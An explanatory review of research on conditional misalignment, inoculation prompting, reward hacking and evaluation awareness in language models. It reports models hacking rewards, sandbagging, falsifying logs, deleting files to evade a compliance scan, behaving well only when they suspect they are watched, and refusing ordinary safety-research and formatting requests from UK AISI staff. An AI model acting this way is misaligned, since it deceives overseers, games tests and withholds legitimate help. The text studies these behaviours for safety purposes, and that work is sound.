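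*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's group then safety-trained the models that had learned to hack, using human feedback and chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions with tools. That percentage is relative to each evaluation's own result before the safety training, so it does not simply reflect more chances to misbehave on agentic tasks.

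Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. As a simplification, suppose a model's tendency to misbehave in context *c* is *u* + *v*(*c*), where *u* is general and *v*(*c*) is specific to the context. Safety training on chat reduces *u* + *v*(chat) by lowering *u*, which improves behaviour everywhere, or by lowering *v*(chat), which improves behaviour only in chat. Tests in chat measure the same sum, so they cannot show which term fell. On the tasks where 70% of the misalignment remained, most of the improvement seems to have been specific to chat.

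In a more controlled test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of a standard set of questions unrelated to code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the figure was 22.3%. Without that instruction, the model gave almost no misaligned answers even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix.

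The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than mixing. After a model had learned to write insecure code, 10,000 examples of helpful conversation reduced its misaligned answers to 0.41%, even with the coding instruction. That rate is low, but still above the rate without the instruction and the untrained model's rate of zero. The experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, and the experimenters knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data. Someone testing an unfamiliar model would be unlikely to think of a cue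 such as fishing trips.

### The same answers, with a different instruction

If a model can learn to misbehave only in certain contexts, developers can try to choose a context that never occurs in deployment. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025 under the same title. Developers keep the flawed training answers but add an instruction that asks for the flaw, and remove that instruction when they deploy the model.

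Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated requests. When the same answers each came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they came with an instruction about capitals instead, it later stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

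They propose that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so the model has less to learn. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each word of a training answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. The derivative of this loss with respect to the word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is *p* − 1. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, the derivative is −0.99, and the update pushes the logit up. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the derivative is −0.1, and the push is about a tenth as large. The instruction does not make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn them.

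Several controls support this explanation. An instruction that resembled a successful one but did not mention the flaw had no effect on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals. Such an invented association could serve as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions that passed a visible test by returning the expected value. With instructions to write code that worked only on that test, the model cheated less after training and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

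The method also helped when the labels were right but the data were unrepresentative. In one set of restaurant reviews, all those that mentioned ambiance were positive and the others were not. A model trained on them did badly when the researchers reversed the pattern. An instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy.

In most of the settings, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, and some still protected it. This does not fit well with the idea that an instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so early in the fine-tuning, and the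 instructions could have started to work then.

Small changes in the wording of a training instruction can matter. In an experiment meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to math problems, telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

The bad behaviour can also return with a suitable prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Given a particular formatting instruction, the model then said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. When training included the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never gave that name without the instruction, but gave it nearly 100% of the time with it. Telling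 the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona returned only with prompts very close to the original.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may be that they tested their models without the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that the source of the training answers may matter, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it wrote itself with the instruction in its prompt. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when prompted with the inoculation instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data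 also lowered the rate. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when they removed it from the same answers.

The few tests in other kinds of training have had mixed results. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave Qwen3-4B modest protection against reward hacking, and the results varied greatly between runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the intervention to midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the misalignment rate was 21% on similar questions, compared with 49% without the intervention, and 17% on other questions, compared with 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

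### Training only on honest solutions

Inoculation is meant to reduce cheating by adding an instruction to cheat during training and removing it afterwards. Removing the instruction before training can instead increase cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) took solutions to programming problems that a model had written under an instruction encouraging it to cheat, kept only the honest ones, and fine-tuned models on them without the instruction. Cheating could increase even on problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

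The dataset had only 146 solutions, all by GPT-4o-mini. Some of the tests were faulty, and cheating meant writing a special case to pass them. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one reader suggested that the language model judge might have missed some cheating solutions. Azarbal replied that she had checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge.

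A more likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, although the final code was honest. The models were therefore learning both to write honest code and to think about the tests. Either effect could be stronger, depending on the model. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training. Every model cheated more often than it did after training on honest solutions with the instruction left in place.

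The post also claims that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating solutions. But as one reader objected, the "ordinary" training kept the instruction to cheat, so it was in effect inoculation prompting, which should reduce cheating when the instruction is absent. The comparison therefore makes the honest solutions look more harmful than they were.

In later work, Azarbal and others reversed the procedure in a method they call recontextualization. They generate answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then reinforce those answers as if the model had given them under more permissive instructions. They aim to make the model behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour.

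### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner thinks the result with honest solutions supports his 2022 argument in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a policy can earn high reward without trying to obtain it. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he compares training to evolution, which did not make people try to have as many children as possible.

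A standard form of the update in reinforcement learning makes the argument clearer. If a model produces output *y* in response to input *x*, its parameters *θ* change by

Δ*θ* = *η* · *A* · ∇ ln *π*(*y* | *x*),

where *π* is the policy, *η* sets the size of the step and *A* is how much better the reward was than expected. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the parameters must move to make *y* more likely. Reward affects only the size and sign of the change. The model need not represent it at all. And because *y* includes any written reasoning as well as the final answer, a good answer also reinforces the reasoning before it, whether or not the reasoning helped. Supervised fine-tuning on selected answers works in much the same way, with *A* equal to 1 for every answer.

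*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) instead describes the policy as maximising reward, because training pushes it to do so. On this account, adding a reward model and a chain-of-thought monitor creates a new reward function with its own flaws, so developers should concentrate on the difference between the reward they give and the reward they want. The penalty in *Steering RL Training* supports that advice, since correcting the reward almost eliminated cheating.

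Both positions can be right about a given experiment, because one describes what a policy computes and the other describes the direction training pushes it. They differ more about the results of long training. A policy with fixed habits earns less than the maximum reward whenever a task does not suit those habits, so with enough training on varied tasks, a policy that works out what each grader rewards (a form of metagaming) should outperform it. Participants in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* disagreed about how much the path of training matters, and 146 examples cannot show what long training would produce.

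Another participant questioned whether the experiment supports Turner's claim about computations. Written reasoning is part of the output, so training on it unsurprisingly produces more of it. Turner's claim also covers the hidden computation that leads to an output, and an update makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of that output, which could involve a different computation. Training on the final answers alone would help to separate the effect of the written reasoning from that of the hidden computation. If cheating no longer increased, the written reasoning would be enough to explain the result, but if it still increased, something less visible in the answers must have passed on the tendency to cheat. Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable experiment.

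### Coverage, reward and context as predictors

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that developers should train models on a wider range of situations. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four, but is more likely to fail on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful on small tasks may not behave well when a user asks it to copy its own parameters out of the company that made it. The essay proposes training on such decisions directly and varying their details. It reports no experiments of its own, and it concedes that the plan could backfire if developers train a model to profess goals that conflict with the rest of its training.

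CoinRun supports the case for coverage, but the added levels helped because their reward was correct. With a flawed reward, more representative tasks can strengthen the wrong behaviour, as they did for policy G. Coverage also doesn't explain the experiment with honest solutions, where cheating increased on problems from the training distribution. A prediction based on the fact that every final answer was honest would also have been wrong. The reasoning in the training data and the absence of the instruction that had prompted it were better clues.

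Context is difficult to use as a predictor because a link between behaviour and context can help or hinder the developer. Inoculation succeeds when a model links bad behaviour to an instruction that users will not give, but the same kind of link makes safety training fail when the model ties good behaviour to the chat setting it was trained in. Developers therefore need to know whether a behaviour will stay in its training context or spread beyond it.

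In the control experiments, an instruction attached to every training example helped only if it described the bad behaviour, and unrelated instructions did little. Yet a request for a Python string became a trigger without describing any misbehaviour. Code-like formatting may have had this effect because it distinguished the bad examples from the harmless ones in the training mix, so the model could use it to predict which kind of answer would follow. An unrelated instruction attached to every example can't distinguish them. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

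Some of the variation would remain even if developers knew the data, the reward and the context exactly. Dubiński and colleagues gave their inoculated models the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked for their names. The models' training differed only in the random seed, but the share of answers that were "Hitler" ranged from 0% to 90%.

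## Experiments on models that recognise a test

In the training experiments, a context such as a fishing trip or a request for a Python string was enough to change how a model behaved. A test can also be such a context, because many safety tests are invented situations and some look invented. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, one simulated user kept voicing a strong opinion and then switching to the opposite one. The model replied that people don't change their minds like that and that it thought the user was testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model points out that car crash tests aren't complicated by the possibility that the test will be recognised.

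Recognising a test, or evaluation awareness, makes a prediction less reliable only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway has an Evaluation Differential of zero. Experimenters therefore have to measure how often a model recognises tests and also find out what it would have done if it hadn't recognised them.

### Remarks, direct questions and activations

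The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it remarks on being tested. A second language model, acting as a judge, searches the model's answers and chain of thought for statements that the situation may be a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into scenarios where the model learns that it will be replaced. The model commented on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic published both sets of figures in the Sonnet 4.5 system card.

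Models' remarks about being tested can be much rarer in tests that are not about alignment. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes an experiment on preference cues in which the rate of such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

Another method is to ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of its answers that were "evaluation". AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The real conversations came from public collections,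 which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

Researchers who can read a model's activations don't have to ask it anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task and differed only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If *a*(*x*) is the list of activations at the last word of prompt *x*, the average difference

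*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(*x*ᵢ, real user) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, evaluator)]

is a direction in the space of activations. A new prompt's score is how far its activations extend along *v*. In six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this score separated real chat messages from the items of an honesty benchmark called MASK, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each network. Random directions did not separate them in the same way. At some other layers the score did worse than chance.

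### Why the measures disagree

UK AISI found remarks about tests nearly five times as often in Sonnet 4.5's output as in Sonnet 4's. But when UK AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models.

A model mentions that it is being tested only if it can recognise the test, considers the possibility without prompting, and writes the thought down. Suppose it can recognise 80% of tests, considers the possibility in half of those, and writes the thought down in 40% of the cases where it does. It then mentions being tested in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16% of tests. If training makes it consider the possibility every time, the rate doubles to 32%, but its answers when asked directly whether it is being tested stay the same.

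Li and colleagues treat remarks as a lower bound on recognition and direct questioning as an upper bound, but either bound can fail. A model may mention that a situation could be a test and then treat it as real, so counting remarks can overstate what it believes. The upper bound depends on honest answers, an assumption that Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. The question may also lead the model to suspect a test. They use the AUROC partly for this reason, since the ranking of transcripts does not change if the question raises suspicion equally for all of them. The AUROC does not correct for a question that raises suspicion more for ambiguous conversations than for obvious tests.

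The wording of the question also affects the score. The study's benchmarks included GDPval, which uses tasks from paid work, and a small version of SWE-bench. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motivation behind transcripts from these two benchmarks, it gave them an average score of at most 0.05, meaning it almost never judged them to be tests. When it was asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it gave them more than 0.89. Both answers are defensible for a real piece of work that somebody has put into a benchmark.

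Li and colleagues also found that a judge's verdict depends on which model took part in the conversation. They had six models judge real conversations involving each of the same six models. All the judges considered Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. Every transcript came from real use, so the identity of the model in the conversation should have explained none of the variation in scores, but it explained 11.25%. The effect remained when the judge rewrote up to nine messages at the end of each conversation.

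Heidari and colleagues compared models' activations with their remarks about being tested, using 1,000 prompts from MASK and three answers to each. In every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that the model recognised a test. The correlation between a prompt's activation score and the judge's score for remarks was at most 0.19 at every layer, and the mutual information was below 0.04 nats, close to what random directions produce.

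These figures would have been low in any case, because there was little variation to explain. All the prompts came from one benchmark, and the judge gave 99.83% of answers from one model, Nemotron, a score of zero. Scores that vary so little can have at most about 0.014 nats of mutual information with any other variable. The comparison shows that the activation score can't predict which prompts will draw a remark, but it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side during generation, remarks became more common. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average score rose by as much as 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, and by about 0.7 and 0.2 in two Olmo models.

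A model's written reasoning may also inaccurately describe the computation that leads to its answer. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which studies models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, lists this among its limitations.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic noticed that Sonnet 4.5 rarely did anything harmful in a test when it said it was being tested. This doesn't show that recognising the test caused the good behaviour, because a crude temptation may be both easy to recognise as a test and easy to resist.

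Discarding the answers that mention a test leaves too little data to judge a model's behaviour. One of Anthropic's tests used 100 "honeypot" prompts, each an invented situation in which the model works alone and has a motive and an opportunity to do wrong. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of its answers and never misbehaved. Discarding those answers would leave fewer than 20, and a model with a true misbehaviour rate of 14% has a 5% chance of completing 20 prompts without misbehaving (0.86²⁰). The remaining answers therefore could not confidently rule out a rate like that of the older Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. They could also include cases in which the model recognised the test without saying so.

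Anthropic's experimenters intervened in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They compared an early post-training version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one to find the features whose activity on alignment tests had grown most. Three of these related to artificiality, and the experimenters labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". A fourth responded to discussions of AI safety. The experimenters added six features found in other ways and four directions made from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn while the model worked through the tests.

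| Test | Prompts | Mentions of a test, no suppression | Misaligned actions, no suppression | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 100 | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 50 | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | – | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made remarks about testing significantly less common, but only some of these suppressions led to misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan will uncover its misconduct, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a log entry. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then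 deleted them.

As a control, the experimenters suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the ten selected features. This reduced remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions, so a general disturbance of the network probably doesn't explain the results. The control doesn't fully cover the four directions made from prompts, whose strengths were set differently. The experimenters also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effect that left the text coherent, and the figure of 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so it is probably somewhat too high for that direction.

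Anthropic emphasises that even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4. The honeypot results support this only weakly, because the difference was two or three percentage points, with a standard error of about four at 100 prompts per model. In addition, Sonnet 4 was tested without suppression and may have recognised some of the scenarios. The comparison is more convincing for research sabotage, where the gap was about 40 points.

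The same treatment had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

The experimenters repeated the suppression in 50 longer conversations, in which another model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing either "fake or suspicious content" or "fictional versus real scenario" increased several kinds of misconduct. In one conversation, the model normally refused to train on user data marked "DO NOT USE". With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy. The increases came mostly from the model complying with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

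In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes the honeypot result as what one would expect if these features affected behaviour through recognition. But a feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice a dishonest request from a real customer. Suppressing it would then make the model more compliant in both tests and deployment, and the increase in misbehaviour would be weak evidence about the effect of recognition. Anthropic acknowledges a general form of this problem, that a direction may combine recognition with ethical behaviour, but considers it unlikely because the features and prompts do not refer to good or bad conduct.

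The experimenters also tested whether the features mattered without intervention, using 1,000 honeypot answers sampled from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. Li and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic again found, this time with Claude Opus 4.7, that steering along directions related to test recognition changes behaviour relevant to safety.

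### Changing the written reasoning

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) instead edited the model's chain of thought, adding or removing reasoning about being in a test. Adding it lowered the rate of covert misbehaviour, and removing it raised the rate. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes the finding for o3, a reasoning model whose production version occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment". These remarks causally influenced how often the model misbehaved.

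Editing text avoids the risk of damaging the network's computation, and anyone can read what the experimenter changed. But a sentence saying that the situation is a test of honesty also reminds the model of honesty, which confounds the result. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test affects Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way, by making the model's ethical principles more salient, and found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators.

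A model's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates Qwen3-32B's remarks on a set of safety prompts into those that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and those that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about ability than after remarks about boundaries. Removing both kinds together could therefore leave overall compliance unchanged even if each kind has a large effect.

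### Where recognition comes from

Anthropic cannot fully explain why Sonnet 4.5 remarks on tests so often, but expects that training on situations resembling the tests contributed. The company had expanded its harmlessness training to cover more of the kinds of behaviour its alignment tests look for, and the honeypots came from a distribution very similar to one used in training. When the developers searched transcripts from the later stages of training, they found remarks like those in the tests, mostly in environments about high-stakes alignment problems. They found none in a smaller search of dangerous-capability tests.

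Selection pressure could produce this pattern unintentionally. If strange, high-pressure scenarios occur in training mainly as exercises in good conduct, recognising that a scenario is strange helps a model predict which conduct earns reward.

A second account does not depend on alignment exercises. In most training tasks, the model sees only some of the grader's criteria. Reasoning about what the grader might check could therefore help on tasks of every kind, and reinforcement learning would strengthen it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this reasoning metagaming. The term covers any reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that goes beyond the scenario the model has been given, whether or not the model has concluded that it is in a test. In one example, a model working on an impossible coding task reasons about whether hidden tests will detect its workaround. In another, a model told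 not to compute with code considers whether anyone could see that it had done so.

One stretch of reinforcement learning in o3's training focused on capabilities, contained no alignment environments, and came before any safety training. During this stretch, the share of alignment test answers in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on capabilities tests, but metagaming in the broad sense increased on both kinds of test. Later training runs at OpenAI also showed an increase.

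Training on alignment exercises can't explain the rise in o3's metagaming, because that stretch of training included none. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either. In Log Falsification, a scenario where the model records measurements under pressure to falsify them, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it afterwards. Of the three steps to a remark, training seems to have changed how often the model considered whether it was being tested or wrote about it, but not its ability to tell. UK AISI's results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest the same.

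It is less certain that metagaming earned more reward, since updates also strengthen reasoning that contributed nothing to a successful output. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this stretch of o3's training, so metagaming did not earn more reward through detected cheating. It may have helped the model guess what an ambiguous task required. One could test this by training copies of the same checkpoint on the same tasks and telling only some of them exactly how the grader works. If hidden criteria drive metagaming, it should increase less in the copies that were told the criteria.

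The two accounts are compatible, and they are based on different companies' models. Capabilities training could teach a model to reason about graders in general, and alignment exercises could then teach it to do so in alignment tests. According to Li and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's figures, the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 stated that it recognised a test rose from 20% to 80% over training, but nobody has published results from the same training without the alignment exercises.

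Both accounts also assume that the model knows what an alignment test looks like. It could have learned this from public writing about AI safety. The AI safety feature in Sonnet 4.5 responds to text about websites such as LessWrong, where researchers discuss these tests. o3 used the name "Redwood", after the research organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with evaluation or deception.

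Heidari and colleagues examined two open Olmo models at four stages of training and found that activations already separated tests from real chat after pre-training alone. The separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of MASK answers with any sign that the model recognised the test rose from 0.9% after pre-training to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% after the final training for reasoning. The pre-trained model answered without a chain of thought, so part of the first increase may have occurred because the fine-tuned model wrote more text in which it could mention being tested.

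*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) also found a large jump early in supervised fine-tuning. One reader suspected that a change of judge model between stages had contributed to the jump, but the reply was that all the results in the post used the same judge.

### Steering o3, and why "eval vs deployment" may be the wrong concept

If o3 had a single internal representation of "test", suppressing it should have had the same kind of effect as in Sonnet 4.5. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried this on o3 and on the checkpoint from the end of the capabilities training, using pairs of prompts that contrasted evaluation with deployment. Steering in a given direction improved behaviour on some tests and worsened it on others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They concluded that "eval vs deployment" is not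 the correct concept, at least for this model.

The model's writing supports them. The model used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or grading it. It used these terms more often as training went on, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario.

Recognition also depended on the model's incentives. In a scenario called Sandbagging QA, the model learns that it is in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. The model's references to the evaluation rose considerably during training. In a second version, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment, so the model has no reason to underperform. References to the evaluation did not increase in this version, although the prompt mentioned an evaluation just as plainly.

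A model that recognises tests may behave well only when it believes someone is watching. That belief can be true or false in deployment as well as in tests. A customer who handles sensitive data might keep few logs, and the model might infer that nobody will review its actions. An experiment that only convinces the model it is in real use would not show how it behaves when it believes it is unwatched, because the model could still believe that a monitor is present.

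Metagaming also does not reliably improve behaviour. In many of OpenAI's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high during capabilities training, while metagaming was common. In one test, the model had answered a survey privately and then had to submit a copy of its answers to a safety board. It considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two versions, and it falsified the copy about as often at the end of training as at the start. A model can also correctly recognise an alignment test but misjudge what it rewards, for instance by concluding that it should follow every instruction.

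### What alignment training changed

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released o3 model with the checkpoint from the end of its capabilities training. Between that checkpoint and release, o3 went through further training, including alignment training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
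| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The increase in Sandbagging QA is the easiest to interpret because the model both wrote more about oversight and misbehaved more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe it as a rare case.

The fall in Log Falsification may be a success, if the model learned to report measurements honestly because it should and so stopped thinking about who checks them. But the model may instead have kept thinking about the checks and stopped writing about them. Either would produce the same two falls in the table, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on a way to distinguish the two explanations. A monitor can also miss metagaming that a model expresses in unfamiliar words, and they needed extensive manual review to notice terms such as "watchers".

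Penalising metagaming that a monitor detects could add to the ambiguity, as could training against other detectors. OpenAI is instead using models' written remarks to check other detection methods while they are still available.

### Making the test harder to recognise

A tester can also change the test instead of the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company's internal coding assistant to see whether it would sabotage safety research. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and computer systems that the tested model deals with. Their version copied the tools and messages of Claude Code, a real coding assistant.

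Researchers distinguished recognition caused by the environment, such as implausible tool results, from recognition caused by the task. To isolate the environment, they summarised real tasks that UK AISI staff had given Claude Code and ran them again in a simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulated transcript came from a sabotage scenario, the models identified it much more reliably, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive.

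The near-chance result calls for some caution, because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts of its own behaviour. Li and colleagues found that verdicts depend on which model took part in a conversation, so this difference could have made the real and simulated transcripts easier or harder to tell apart.

When the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the suspicion may be impossible to remove. Developers rarely give current models the chance to sabotage safety research, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test when it gets that chance. Souly and colleagues point out that this does no harm if the same task would raise the same suspicion in deployment. But the test represents deployment only while models remain equally suspicious of such work. If AI companies begin to assign it routinely, the suspicion may fade and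 the old results may no longer apply.

Across all the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. When asked directly, the Opus 4.5 preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at distinguishing sabotage scenarios from real use, so its lower rate of remarks doesn't mean it had lost the ability. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but Souly and colleagues could not see its reasoning.

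The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged some cases, but every case the researchers reviewed was a false alarm. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice outside the tests, when UK AISI staff asked for help with their own work. One of those requests was for help formatting the text of these scenarios.

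The simulation also applies its own selection pressure. The model simulating the user can rewind a conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or says that it is in a test. Results from the final attempt therefore favour conversations in which the tested model does not mention a test. It may have recognised the test in some of these without saying so. Souly and colleagues expect the effect to be minor at present, because the simulating model does little to optimise for it.

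### Recognition that leaves no trace

Measuring silent recognition requires a sign that doesn't depend on what the model writes about being tested. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* uses models that Hua and colleagues had trained to believe they should add type hints, an optional kind of label in Python code, whenever someone is evaluating them. Extra type hints then show that a model has recognised a test, even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. By default, nearly all the extra type hints came with a written remark about the test. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, there was significant silent recognition.

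This is reassuring about models that reason at length, but the models tested had learned a harmless habit and had no incentive to conceal it. It would be risky to assume the same of a model whose training had penalised remarks about tests.

Other evidence is less direct. Anthropic's experimenters exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 when choosing each word. If *z* is the word's logit, they used

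*z*(Sonnet 4.5) + *α* [*z*(Sonnet 4.5) − *z*(Sonnet 4)].

At *α* = 0, the model is ordinary Sonnet 4.5. At *α* = 1, the exaggerated model pointed out tests more often and earlier in its answers, including in a scenario where ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not done so. The tendency may have been present in Sonnet 4.5 without appearing in its answers. But the procedure amplifies small differences, so the exaggerated model may also remark on tests that the original did not recognise.

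Reports about newer models suggest that models' remarks about being tested are becoming a less dependable guide to whether they recognise a test. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as if it recognised tests without mentioning this in its chain of thought. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most of the open-weight models made almost no such remarks in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. Removing instructions about metacognition from the prompt eliminated recognition even in capable models, so a low rate of remarks can depend on the prompt. A high rate can also make an evaluation unusable. In a case cited by Heidari and colleagues, a frontier model said it was in a test so often that an outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable and declined to issue an alignment assessment.

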